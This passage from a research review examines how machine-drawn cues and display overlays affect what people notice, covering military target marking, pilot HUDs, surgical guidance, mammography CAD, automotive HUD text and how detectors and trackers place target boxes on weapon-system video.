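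The group with missing marks searched longer as more tanks went unmarked, instead of relaxing when the system marked nothing. Monfort and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people searched better with a system that missed as many as 70 percent of targets than with no system. But these people had good reason to stay alert. Monfort's participants had practiced with a system that was right only a quarter of the time, and even when the system was 85 percent reliable, they encountered six unmarked tanks in nine pictures. People would have much less reason to keep looking if the software missed only one tank in a thousand.

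The same result is relevant to tunneling, because many pictures contained both marked and unmarked tanks. If a mark always drew attention away from the other tanks in a picture, people should have missed more unmarked tanks than at baseline. Better detection of the marked tanks could have hidden such a loss, but only a small one at 25 percent reliability, when 9 of the 36 tanks had marks. This task should produce less tunneling than the Army experiment. People had to find every tank, so the first report didn't end the search, and the unmarked tanks were as common and familiar as the marked ones.

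Monfort and colleagues found that how reliable marks had to be to help depended on whether the system made false marks or missed targets, how far away the targets were, and whether performance was measured by misses, false reports or search time. False marks did the most harm when tanks were distant, because people could not easily check them. The researchers therefore suggest that if software can't mark distant targets reliably enough, designers might have it mark only the near ones and ask soldiers to search the distance themselves. But that would put marked and unmarked targets in the same view, which is the condition that produced tunneling in the Army experiment. Designers would first need to test how many distant targets people miss when there are marks in the foreground.

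### Faster searches and fewer checks

Carefully comparing every marked object with the target, or looking around it for something more important, takes up some of the time the cue saved, but an observer who never checks repeats every mistake the software makes. Warden and colleagues refer to a "lumberjack" principle, by which automation that helps more when it is right does more damage when it is wrong, as a taller tree falls harder.

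Their figures show when the exchange is worthwhile. If r is the share of cues that are right, the expected accuracy in percent is

with the arrow: 89r + 13(1 − r)

with the picture: 80r + 43(1 − r)

With five cues in six correct, as in the experiment, these come to about 76 and 74 percent, compared with 65 percent unaided. The arrow beats unaided search when more than about 68 percent of cues are correct, and beats the picture when more than about 77 percent are. Both thresholds hold only if people treat the cues the same way at any level of reliability, which is doubtful because Yeh and Wickens found that people relied less on cues that were often wrong.

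The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. In 100 searches with five cues in six correct, people using the arrow would make about 14.5 errors with wrong cues and 9 with right ones. People using the picture would make about 9.5 errors with wrong cues and 17 with right ones. The arrow produces fewer errors in total, but the picture is safer if an error with a wrong cue does more than 1.5 times as much harm as one with a right cue. This is easily true if the look-alike is a civilian truck and the observer is choosing something to shoot at. For finding a lost tool, the arrow would be better and much quicker.

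More reliable software reduces this problem, although people may check it less. Warden and colleagues cite evidence that users are more likely to miss an automation failure when failures are rare. But if a system were right 99 percent of the time, people who accepted every wrong cue would accept 1 wrong cue per 100 searches. With the arrow in this experiment, they would accept or otherwise mishandle between 14 and 15. The better software would do more harm in this way only if people checked it less and its errors were also far more serious.

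This calculation doesn't cover targets that the software never marks. A buyer would also need to know what share of important targets the system leaves unmarked, and how many of those targets people find with the marks switched on.

### Showing the system's confidence

If people can't check every cue, the software could show them which ones need checking. A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each cue is to be right, for example as a percentage, a color, or a solid or broken outline.

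A general warning that cues can be wrong seems to be a poor substitute for knowing which ones to doubt. The students whom Warden's group had warned about wrong cues took no longer to search, on average, than those who had been told the cues were always right. They slowed down somewhat when a cue was wrong, which suggests that some of them had doubts, but they still usually gave the wrong answer. Monfort's participants knew that some systems were better than others and rated their trust in each one after using it. They gave similar ratings to systems that produced false marks and systems that missed targets, even though false marks hurt their performance much more. People may therefore be unable to judge from experience how much a system is harming their performance.

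A good confidence display could save checking time while still catching most wrong marks. Suppose that 17 of 100 marks are wrong and that a proper check takes 30 seconds, the difference in time between accepting and rejecting a wrong arrow in Warden's experiment. Checking all 100 takes 50 minutes. If the system labels 30 marks as doubtful and these include 14 of the 17 wrong ones, the observer can check those 30 in 15 minutes and leave only 3 wrong marks unchecked. But if the labels are unrelated to which marks are wrong, the 30 would include only about 5 wrong ones, and the other 12 would go unchecked and appear reliable.

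Much therefore depends on whether the software gives lower confidence to marks that are likely to be wrong. Warden's look-alikes differed from the real targets in only two features, and her group chose them to represent the kind of error that machine learning might make. Software that confuses two similar objects could well report high confidence in its mistake. Warden and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with real machine vision, because they scripted the errors themselves. A repeat could also test whether the software's confidence values separate right marks from wrong ones.

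Aviation researchers have tested a simpler version, called a likelihood alert, which has three stages of warning instead of two. Pilots used the alerts to detect conflicts with other aircraft while doing a second task. They did worse at the second task when the system gave more false alarms, and the extra stage did not make up for this. This is weak evidence about marks on a scene, because an alert interrupts a person doing something else, whereas a mark guides a search already under way. Still, it suggests that grading a false alarm may not stop it from taking up attention.

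Confidence displays may encourage designers to show more marks. Detection software draws a mark when its evidence passes a threshold. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, designers usually set this threshold low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. The marks are then much less reliable when real targets are rare. Suppose that software marks 95 percent of targets and 5 percent of other objects. If one object in ten is a target, about 68 percent of the marks are right. If one in a hundred is a target, only about 16 percent are right, although the software's error rates are the same.

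In Monfort's experiment, false marks led people to miss tanks that the system had marked correctly, and all the marks looked alike. Making doubtful marks faint and strong ones bold might do less harm, or people might ignore the faint marks and miss the real targets among them. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far soldiers can lower the threshold for marking targets, partly because soldiers may not notice their own performance getting worse.

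Adding information doesn't necessarily make people more careful, either. In the later experiments in which people searched for routine targets and unmarked explosive devices, those shown both a picture of the target and an arrow were slightly more likely to follow a wrong cue than those shown a single cue, even though the pair might seem to combine the picture's accuracy with the arrow's speed.

Confidence values also can't alert people to an object the software hasn't detected, since there is no mark to attach them to. They might also increase tunneling. Yeh and Wickens's participants missed more of the unexpected targets when cues were perfectly reliable, and a mark labeled 99 percent is much like such a cue to the person looking at it. A mark labeled 60 percent might instead prompt a wider search. Researchers could test this by placing the same unmarked target beside marks with a high,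 low or no confidence value and comparing how often people miss it.

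## How overlaid symbols hide and crowd the scene

Overlaid symbols can cause an observer to miss an object even without attentional tunneling, because they make the object harder to see. A symbol can cover the object, lower its contrast with the background, or crowd it without covering it.

On a see-through display, the main problem for an object directly behind a symbol is contrast. The symbol consists of light added to the view, so it brightens the object and the background by the same amount, and the difference between them becomes a smaller share of the total. Let R be the symbol's contrast ratio, which is the brightness of the symbol and background together divided by the brightness of the background alone. Then

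contrast behind the symbol = contrast without the symbol / R

When a head-up symbol adds as much light as the sky behind it (an R of 2), an aircraft 20 percent darker than the sky looks only 10 percent darker where the symbol crosses it. A solid line that software draws on video replaces the picture beneath it, so it hides that part of the object completely.

How long an object stays hidden depends on how the symbol moves. On a helmet display, a screen-referenced symbol slides across the scene whenever the observer's head turns, so it soon uncovers whatever was behind it. A world-referenced symbol stays on its object, so any detail it covers there remains hidden.

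### The trade-off between clutter and scanning

Designers can avoid overlay clutter by showing the information elsewhere, such as on an instrument panel or a tablet, but users then have to look back and forth. Researchers call this the scan-clutter trade-off, and the better choice depends largely on the task. Warden and colleagues (2022) explain this with Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle, which says that two pieces of information should be close together if a person has to combine them but may be better apart if the person needs only one. Someone following an arrow to a tank has to combine the display with the scene, but someone looking for an unmarked soldier needs only the scene, so an arrow to something else adds clutter.

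*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 effect sizes from 17 studies. With overlaid displays, people responded faster on tasks that combined the two sources, and they were no less accurate. With separate displays, they were more accurate on tasks that required attention to only one source. The evidence is less extensive than 82 results might suggest, because results from the same study are seldom independent.

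Overlaying dense images can also make it harder to combine their information. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* that laying maps on top of one another makes it harder both to concentrate on one map and to compare them. This may cancel out the scanning time that overlay saves.

### Extra symbols on head-up and helmet displays

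In *Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays*, Wickens and Ververs cite a military accident in which a pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The official report concluded that the pilot had probably fixated on a HUD that was too bright and had too many symbols, and it named the HUD as a contributing factor. The accident can't show whether the pilot would have seen the barrier if the HUD had displayed fewer symbols.

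Wickens and Ververs tested the effect of extra symbols with 24 licensed pilots in a simulator. The pilots followed changing instructions for heading, airspeed and altitude while watching for helicopters, which appeared far ahead in the part of the view the HUD's symbols occupied. The same symbols appeared either head-up or on a monitor 65 centimeters away. In some sessions the display showed only what the pilots needed, and in others it also showed irrelevant items such as engine speed, wind and the time.

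The extra symbols slowed the pilots' detection of the helicopters. Even so, pilots saw the helicopters 0.66 seconds sooner on average with the HUD than with the monitor, so reduced scanning helped detection more than clutter hindered it. These helicopters appeared repeatedly and the pilots expected them, unlike the airliner on the runway in other experiments.

The slowdown occurred with both the overlay and the panel display. Symbols on a panel can't cover a helicopter outside, so hiding can't fully explain the slowdown. The pilots also took longer to notice new instructions on the crowded display. They probably spent more time finding the numbers they needed, which left less time to look outside. Removing irrelevant symbols may therefore help people notice outside objects even when the display isn't an overlay.

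In two experiments published in 2003, Yeh and colleagues compared helmet-mounted and hand-held displays for finding targets on the ground. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, a 2001 conference paper by Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiments. Participants had to detect and identify targets hidden in terrain and report their direction while monitoring something on the display. In the first experiment, the display showed few symbols, and the researchers varied how precisely the cues indicated a target's position. In the second, the display was full of information, and the researchers varied the precision more widely.

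On the sparse display, helmet-mounted cues helped people more with marked targets than hand-held cues did, whether or not the cues were precise. The helmet display had no advantage for unmarked targets. This makes sense because the helmet display helps by letting the observer read a cue without looking down, and unmarked targets have no cue.

When the helmet display also showed information that the task didn't require, people detected targets less well with it than with the hand-held display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. Imprecise cues may have contributed, since they leave a larger area to search, and people with a helmet display have to search it through the symbols. The good results with sparse displays may therefore not hold once designers add maps, messages and the positions of other units.

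### A map laid over a landscape

In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of crowding a scene without hiding it. They analyzed results from 49 psychology students who wore an augmented-reality headset. The headset showed a photograph of a landscape with four camouflaged objects, and a simple map with a transparent background. The map appeared either about 32 centimeters in front of the photograph or beside it.

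Each question the students answered was about either the photograph alone, such as whether it contained an enemy tank, or the map alone, such as whether one mountain was higher than another. The map's symbols never covered the objects in the photograph.

Students took an average of 7.90 seconds to answer with the map laid over the photograph and 7.45 seconds with the two side by side (p = .014). With the overlay, they made more errors about the photograph (d = 0.50) but fewer about the map (d = 0.38). Symbols can therefore make people miss or misidentify objects that remain fully visible.

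Warden and colleagues attribute these opposite effects to a tendency to favor whatever seems closer to the body, since nearby things are more likely to be threats. Students may also have read the map better in the overlay because both pictures were straight ahead. In the side-by-side layout, each was off-center, and together they spanned about 45 degrees, slightly more than the headset's 43-degree field of view. The overlay's central position should have helped students with the photograph too, but they still did worse on it, so the experiment may understate the harm from crowding.

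The group also varied clutter by using maps with an average of 4, 15 or 22 symbols. The researchers scored both pictures with a measure called feature congestion, which rises as colors, contrast and line directions vary more. With the overlay, students were slower and less accurate when either picture was more cluttered.

Warden and colleagues suggest that clutter on the map slowed searches of the photograph more than it slowed map reading, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant for the logarithms of the response times but not for the times themselves (p = .16), and there was no such difference in errors. According to the method description, questions about the photograph always paired a cluttered map with an equally cluttered photograph, although a caption in the same article contradicts this. If the description is right, clutter in the photograph could have caused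 the extra delay.

The researchers had expected the gap in depth to help people separate the map from the photograph. They conclude that the headset eliminated the loss of speed and accuracy they had measured with overlays on a flat desktop screen. Their results don't support this for speed, because the overlay slowed students by 0.45 seconds, compared with about 0.5 seconds in the desktop experiment. Students also made more errors about the photograph with the overlay, and searching the photograph is the task that most resembles looking for an unmarked target. The total number of errors stayed about the same because they made fewer errors about the map.

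### Telling friend from foe

A mark overlaid on an object can help people find it but make it harder to identify. An observer can find a tank if its shape stands out, and a mark makes it stand out more. But the observer may need a small detail, such as an insignia or the direction of the gun, to tell whose tank it is, and a thin line in the mark can hide that detail.

In the 1998 Army experiment, observers had to distinguish friendly tanks and soldiers, which faced left, from enemy ones, which faced right. Yeh and colleagues warned that the world-referenced reticle, which lay directly over the tank, might hide which way it faced. Observers identified targets less accurately with the world-referenced symbols than with the screen-referenced ones (p = .05), although accuracy was above 90 percent with both. Military participants also took 0.6 seconds longer with the world-referenced symbols,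 a large delay for a judgment that took less than a second on average. Civilians took about as long with either kind.

Observers showed the same pattern with the soldiers, which never had a reticle, so Yeh and colleagues concluded that something other than the reticle had caused the difference. They left the cause unexplained. One possibility is the heading scale, which the world-referenced version drew along the horizon, where it could have crossed or crowded distant targets, whether or not the system had marked them.

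The 0.6-second delay is also less certain than the published test suggests (t(46) = 5.51, p < .0001). Only about four military participants used each kind of display, so the 46 degrees of freedom imply that the test treated repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. The main analysis, which accounted for repeated measurements, gave only weak evidence that the display affected military and civilian participants differently (p = .10).

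This experiment is not evidence that a reticle hides identifying details, though the idea remains plausible. Researchers could test it by showing the same tanks with a reticle across them, a box around them, or no mark, while keeping every other symbol the same.

### Fewer, dimmer and lower symbols

The evidence most strongly supports removing symbols that the user doesn't need. Extra symbols slowed the pilots in Wickens and Ververs's simulator and the students with the headset, and they turned the helmet display from the better choice into the worse one in Yeh's 2003 experiments. Deciding what to remove is difficult because a pilot searching for traffic may not need the wind speed but may want it a minute later when preparing to land.

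Dimming the symbols is a compromise that keeps them available but reduces their interference with the scene. Wickens and Ververs tried three levels of brightness with 20 pilots in a simpler simulation. Brightness did not significantly affect how quickly the pilots saw other aircraft. But even the brightest symbols were faint. Their average R in clear weather was 1.35, which leaves an aircraft behind a symbol with about 74 percent of its contrast. The faint symbols were hard to read, and pilots followed the instructions on the display less well head-up than head-down, where the same symbols stood out against a black background.

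In the helicopter simulation, dimming the whole display again did not significantly change how quickly pilots saw the helicopters. This was a weak test because R fell only from about 2.15 to 1.95, which would raise the contrast of an object behind a symbol by about a tenth. Dimming only the irrelevant symbols reduced the delay in detecting helicopters but did not clearly help pilots read the symbols they needed. They still noticed new instructions later than when the irrelevant symbols were absent (p = .04).

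Designers can also move symbols away from the center of the view. In the 2022 toy-block experiment, Warden and colleagues showed each cue either in the center of the headset's display or about 15 degrees lower. Searches took an average of 6.48 seconds with central cues and 7.29 seconds with lower ones. Nearly all of this difference came from the picture of the target, which people used 2.2 seconds faster when it was in the center. The arrow's position made no reliable difference, and neither did the map's. (The article's discussion credits the arrow with the benefit of a central position, which contradicts its own statistics.)

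An arrow or a small map could therefore sit below the line of sight without making a marked target much harder to find. However, this experiment did not test whether a clearer center would make people miss fewer unmarked targets while a cue points to something else.

Moving symbols can bring back some of the scanning that the overlay was supposed to remove. In the 1998 experiment, the world-referenced heading scale stayed on the horizon, so it left the display when observers looked down at a target. They had to look up again to read it and took longer to report the target's bearing than observers whose scale stayed in view (p = .03).

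None of these experiments tested thinner lines or removed a mark once the observer had found the target. A thinner line covers less of the object but may be too faint to guide the eye. Removing the mark would clear the view just when the observer needs to identify the target. But the target would then be easier to lose if it moved behind trees or the observer looked away, so the observer would need a way to bring the mark back.

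Researchers could test the effect of removing the reticle by making a small change to the Army task. When observers pressed the button to report a target, the reticle would disappear in half the searches and stay in the other half. If the reticle hides useful detail, observers should tell friend from foe more accurately once it is gone. The experimenters could also put an unmarked soldier close to the tank and ask observers to report anything else they saw before moving on. This would test whether removing the reticle also helps observers notice other objects.

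## Missed objects in surgery, radiology and driving

Most participants in the cueing experiments were students, and nearly all the scenes were simulated. Researchers have tested doctors on real scans and realistic operations, and one group has tested drivers in a real car.

### Stray objects in surgery

Surgical guidance systems use a patient's earlier scans to show where arteries, nerves and other structures lie beneath the surface. Some show this on a separate screen, and others overlay it on the picture from an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on whether such overlays make people miss things.

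In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen saw the endoscope image with outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries laid over it, and 17 saw the image alone. The view also included a screw and a critical complication, an optic nerve draped into the sinus. The experimenters had not mentioned either one.

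Participants with the overlay steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of 17 without it. If the overlay had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur in about 3 of every 10,000 experiments.

These counts include people who reported an object only when asked about it directly. When the experimenters first asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 4 of the 32 said yes. Some later answers may have been guesses, but both groups answered the same questions, so guessing is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Hults and colleagues also point out that someone who notices one odd object may start looking for another. By the published counts, only two people noticed both, so this can't have changed the result much.

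Dixon's group then tested 50 experienced endoscope users with the same guidance, shown to half of them as an overlay and to the other half on a second monitor. Long had similarly shown pilots the same symbols head-up and head-down. Eight of the 25 people with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so it is only suggestive. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve.

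Another experiment in the review suggests that guidance on a separate screen can also make people miss objects. Fifty medical students and junior doctors, none with endoscopic experience, guided a probe through a model head to find an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Nine of 10 noticed a stray surgical clip without guidance, compared with 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen. The three kinds of overlay gave similar results, with the clip noticed by 2 of 10 using solid shapes, 4 of 10 using a wire mesh, and 4 of 10 using partly transparent outlines that appeared only on demand.

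In total, 14 of the 40 people with guidance noticed the clip. If guidance had no effect, a difference this large from the unguided group would occur by chance in about two of every thousand experiments. But groups of 10 are too small to show whether overlays did more harm than the separate screen.

Every kind of guidance also made the task faster. People with guidance probably inspected less along the way, like observers who follow an arrow to a tank. That would explain why guidance on a separate screen also led them to miss the clip. Looking at the screen could have contributed too, since they couldn't see the clip while doing so.

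The systematic review *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests placing guidance beside the surgical view, because even an overlay perfectly aligned with the patient can distract from important events. The screw experiment gives this advice some support, but the clip experiment suggests that moving the guidance would solve only part of the problem.

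The fourth experiment found no harm from overlays. Seventy-three surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of a robotic operation to remove part of a kidney, with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or no overlay. A swab lay near the edge of the picture and a suture near the center. About half the participants had to count the movements of two instruments, while the rest only watched.

| | Noticed the swab | Noticed the suture |
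|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 7 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Wireframe overlay | 7 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Solid overlay | 5 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Counting movements | 3 of 39 | 35 of 39 |
| Only watching | 16 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

Counting caused far more people to miss the swab. The experimenters suggest that overlays did harm in earlier studies because having to manage the guidance equipment as well made the task harder.

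But the people watching the video had no use for the overlay, because they weren't navigating and the outlines couldn't help them count. An overlay that people don't need may be easier to ignore than one they are following to a target. The estimate for the swab, about 5 additional misses per 100 with the overlay, is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 fewer to 26 more, so the effect could be as large as the 19 additional misses in the Army experiment. The interval for the suture makes an increase of more than about 16 per 100 unlikely.

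None of this shows how often guidance causes surgeons to miss things in real operations. According to *Evaluating the impact of image guidance in the surgical setting*, another systematic review, clinical studies report the usual patient outcomes but neglect the effects on the surgeon.

### What radiologists miss without any marks

Radiologists can miss large abnormalities even when no software has marked the image. In the best-known example that Hults and colleagues review, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules (small growths). The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

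Radiologists can also miss medically important findings, which they have less reason to filter out than a gorilla. In a later experiment, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule.

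Being told what to look for can greatly improve detection. In a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two other radiologists, who knew which kind of lesion to look for, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

But directing the search doesn't always help. In another experiment, doctors read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found about as many abnormalities in the other one. They detected an average of 1.76 of the 4 abnormalities. Radiologists are also responsible for spotting incidental findings, so the doctors may have kept some attention on the other organ.

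Radiologists may also stop searching too early after finding one abnormality and miss a second, an error they call "satisfaction of search." Software that marks abnormalities could make this worse by leading radiologists to the first one sooner.

It is unclear how well experience protects people from missing unexpected objects. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, about 58 percent of police trainees and 33 percent of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. In the radiology experiments, experience made little measurable difference, but most of the samples were small. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found little relation between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects, so employers probably can't solve the problem by hiring people who score well on attention tests. Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by someone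 with different expectations or goals, to whom the missed object would be relevant.

### Software marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on mammograms and other scans. The radiologist has to judge each marked place and also find any cancer the software did not mark. CAD is the closest civilian parallel to target boxes on video, but unlike in the Army experiment, the marked and unmarked targets are of the same kind and equally important.

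In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, Zheng, Ganott and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read the same mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks. The marks covered either 90 or 50 percent of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists were more accurate with the best set than without marks. As the marks got worse, the radiologists became less accurate and missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas.

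This seems to conflict with Yeh and Wickens's finding that people noticed more unexpected targets when cues were less reliable. But the radiologists had to examine and dismiss the false marks, which may have left them less time and attention for the rest of the image. In a similar result from Monfort's group, false marks on houses made people miss tanks. Unreliable marks can help people notice other objects by making them doubt the marks, but can also make them miss objects because checking the marks takes time and attention.

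In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to study why CAD might make people miss targets. Their 47 participants, who had no medical training, searched for a target in artificial visual noise. Some had the help of a system that marked 75 percent of targets and 10 percent of distractors. In the first of two experiments, people with marks did better overall, but they were more likely to miss an unmarked target than people without marks were to miss an equivalent one. They also looked at a smaller part of the image.

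In the second experiment, the marks mainly helped people judge what an object was rather than decide where to look. They gave no overall benefit and did not significantly increase misses of unmarked targets, although people again looked at less of the image. Marks may therefore be both most useful and most harmful when they guide the search.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested in the laboratory how software that marks suspected cancers affects the search for rare ones. Participants found more cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it failed to mark a cancer, they missed it more often than they did without the software.

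Overall accuracy can improve despite this loss because good software leaves few cancers unmarked. Let s be the share of cancers it marks, g the gain in detection of marked cancers, and c the loss in detection of unmarked ones. Then

change in overall detection = sg − (1 − s)c

In a hypothetical example, radiologists find 80 percent of cancers unaided, and software marks 90 percent of cancers. With the marks, the radiologists find 95 percent of the marked cancers but only 60 percent of the others. Overall detection rises to 91.5 percent, but detection of unmarked cancers falls by 20 percentage points, assuming they are as hard to see as the marked ones. A study that reports only overall accuracy can conceal this large loss.

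Marks from current AI systems also change where radiologists look. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists who read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. AI support raised the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases, from 0.94 to 0.97. With AI, radiologists looked directly at less of the breast (about 9.5 percent of its area instead of 11.1 percent) and looked longer at the areas with lesions.

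Neglecting an area does harm only if it contains a cancer that the software missed, and the average accuracy figures don't show how often that happened.

The largest test so far is a Swedish trial called MASAI, which assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse. If the marks had caused radiologists to overlook many cancers, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group.

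The trial could still have missed a smaller loss. About 8 women per 1,000 had cancer. If the software left a tenth of the cancers unmarked and radiologists found 20 percentage points fewer of those, they would miss only 0.16 more cancers per 1,000 women. Better detection of the marked cancers could easily outweigh that. The AI also selected which examinations got two readers, so the trial tested a whole screening procedure, not just the marks.

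### Marks before, after or on request

If marks reduce how much of an image people search, showing them after an initial search might help. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998, it expected radiologists to read each image unaided and then check the marks.

In *The Optimal Use of Computer Aided Detection to Find Low Prevalence Cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared ways of presenting computer-aided detection marks. In the first experiment, some participants saw the marks with the image, while others could choose whether to see them. In the second, some had the marks from the start, while others saw them only after searching the image themselves. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall without raising more false alarms.

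When readers first search an image unaided, they have already covered it before a mark can direct their attention to one part. The marks can then reveal something they missed. This takes longer because each image needs a second look, and a busy reader who knows that marks are coming might hurry through the first search. An experiment with a fixed procedure can't show whether readers would keep searching properly over months of work.

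Showing marks only on request preserves the unaided search only if people wait until late in the search to ask, and the marks can't help people who never ask. Kunar's participants used them in just 34 percent of searches. In the clip experiment, 4 of 10 people noticed the clip with the on-demand overlay, the same as with guidance on a separate screen. But people needed that guidance to steer a probe, so they couldn't save it for a final check.

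### Text messages on a windshield

Automotive HUDs may soon show messages unrelated to driving. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) studied what drivers miss while reading such messages. On a closed 3.5-kilometer test road, 24 people aged 19 to 44 followed a car 150 meters ahead at 56 kilometers per hour, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. On most stretches, they also read text messages aloud from the HUD.

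The drivers had to report a brake light on the car ahead, which came on for about two seconds. They also had to report two objects beside the road, a child-sized mannequin and a gray wooden target 18 centimeters across. They knew what to look for and had completed a practice lap.

In 576 events, drivers missed 42 objects or lights and reported 18 late. The experiment had the same number of events for each message length, so the miss rates can be calculated from the published counts.

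| Text on the HUD | Events | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 4 | 3% |
| One line | 144 | 9 | 6% |
| Two lines | 144 | 14 | 10% |
| Three lines | 144 | 15 | 10% |

Reading therefore added about 6 misses per 100. Drivers also reacted later to what they did see. They reported things an average of about 46 meters away without text and 35 meters with two or three lines of text, a delay of about 0.7 seconds at that speed. This estimate is less certain because noise and sun glare left usable distances for only about half of the events.

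The brake light accounted for 32 of the 42 misses. The other 10 were wooden targets, and drivers missed none of the mannequins. The researchers had expected more misses at the side of the road, and they conclude that inattentional blindness was more common in the center of the view. But the light went out after two seconds, whereas drivers could report the roadside objects until they passed them. Reading even a one-line message took an average of 2.37 seconds, so the light could come on and go out while a driver was reading one.

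Eye tracking was available for 55 of the 60 missed or late events. In 33 of them, the driver looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second but did not report it. Twenty-nine of these 33 involved the brake light. In 5 others, the driver never looked at the object, and in the remaining 17, the driver looked at it but responded late.

The 33 cases may not be strong evidence that people can look at something without seeing it, because the eye tracker recorded only the direction of gaze. The text appeared about 3 meters away, closer than the car ahead, so a driver reading a word in line with the brake light would count as having looked at the light. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether drivers were focusing on the display or on the road. Only 4 of the 33 cases, all involving the wooden target, occurred away from the center.

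The experiment also didn't include the same messages on a dashboard or phone, so it doesn't show whether a HUD is worse than other places to read them. It does show that reading on a HUD makes drivers miss more than they do when driving without reading. A driver who looks down at a phone might miss the brake light even more often. Afterwards, most of the drivers said they had felt aware of their surroundings at least sometimes, and 80 percent said they would not consider the HUD safe to use while driving.

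Text on a head-worn display may slow people's searches even when they try to ignore it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Through the Google Glass* (Lewis and Neider, 2016), students searched a computer screen for a letter while a single word appeared on the display. The word slowed a search of about 5.4 seconds by roughly half a second, even among students told to ignore it, but they were no less accurate.

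Graphics that fill the surroundings can also make people less aware of real objects. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025) had people wear a headset and walk through a building, searching for real and virtual gems. When the headset added many more virtual objects and wall coverings, people were less aware of a conspicuous model of Godzilla unrelated to the search.

Graphics that mark hazards resemble target boxes more closely than text messages do. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which world-referenced boxes around pedestrians or a braking car made drivers less likely to overlook them. Researchers still need to test whether drivers with such boxes miss more of the pedestrians the system fails to detect.

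## Machine-drawn target boxes on weapon-system video

Aided target recognition software finds possible targets in sensor images and marks them for a human operator. On video, the mark is usually a target box drawn around the object, like the boxes some experimental car displays draw around pedestrians. The operator decides what to do about the object. Civilians and threats without a box are uncued, as the nuclear device was in the Army experiment. How many of them an operator faces depends partly on how the software produces its boxes.

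### How software draws a box

The software finds objects with a detector, usually a neural network. Engineers train it on images in which people have labeled the objects, using a fixed list of classes such as tank, truck and missile launcher. For each video frame, the detector proposes many rectangular regions and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The software draws boxes only around regions that score above a threshold.

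Several regions usually overlap the same object, so many detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete its neighbors. A common measure of overlap is

overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

and a common rule deletes the lower-scoring box if the overlap exceeds 0.5. This rule can remove a real object. Suppose two people each fill a box 10 pixels wide and 30 pixels high, and one stands 3 pixels to the side of the other. Their boxes share 210 pixels and cover 390, an overlap of 0.54, so the software draws one box for two people.

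A detector examines each frame separately, so its boxes can flicker as scores rise above and fall below the threshold. A second program, the tracker, matches boxes from frame to frame and predicts where each object will be next. Trackers often wait for several detections before showing a box, which removes brief false alarms. A rock that exceeds the threshold in 5 percent of frames will do so in three given frames in a row about once in 8,000 tries. But a half-hidden truck that the detector finds in half of the frames will pass the same test only one time in eight. These figures assume that errors in successive frames are unrelated. In real video, a rock that looks like a truck in one frame usually looks like one in the next, so waiting removes fewer false alarms.

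The tracker also determines where the box goes when the detector loses the object. *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* (Tweedell, 2022) describes two methods that the Army Research Laboratory considered for rifles. In one, motion sensors help keep the box at the target's last known place in the surroundings, so the box moves across the picture as the rifle turns. In the other, the box stays at the target's last known place in the picture, which works as long as the soldier keeps aiming at the target. With either method, a box could remain on the screen after the target has moved, and a civilian who walked into that spot would appear to be the marked object.

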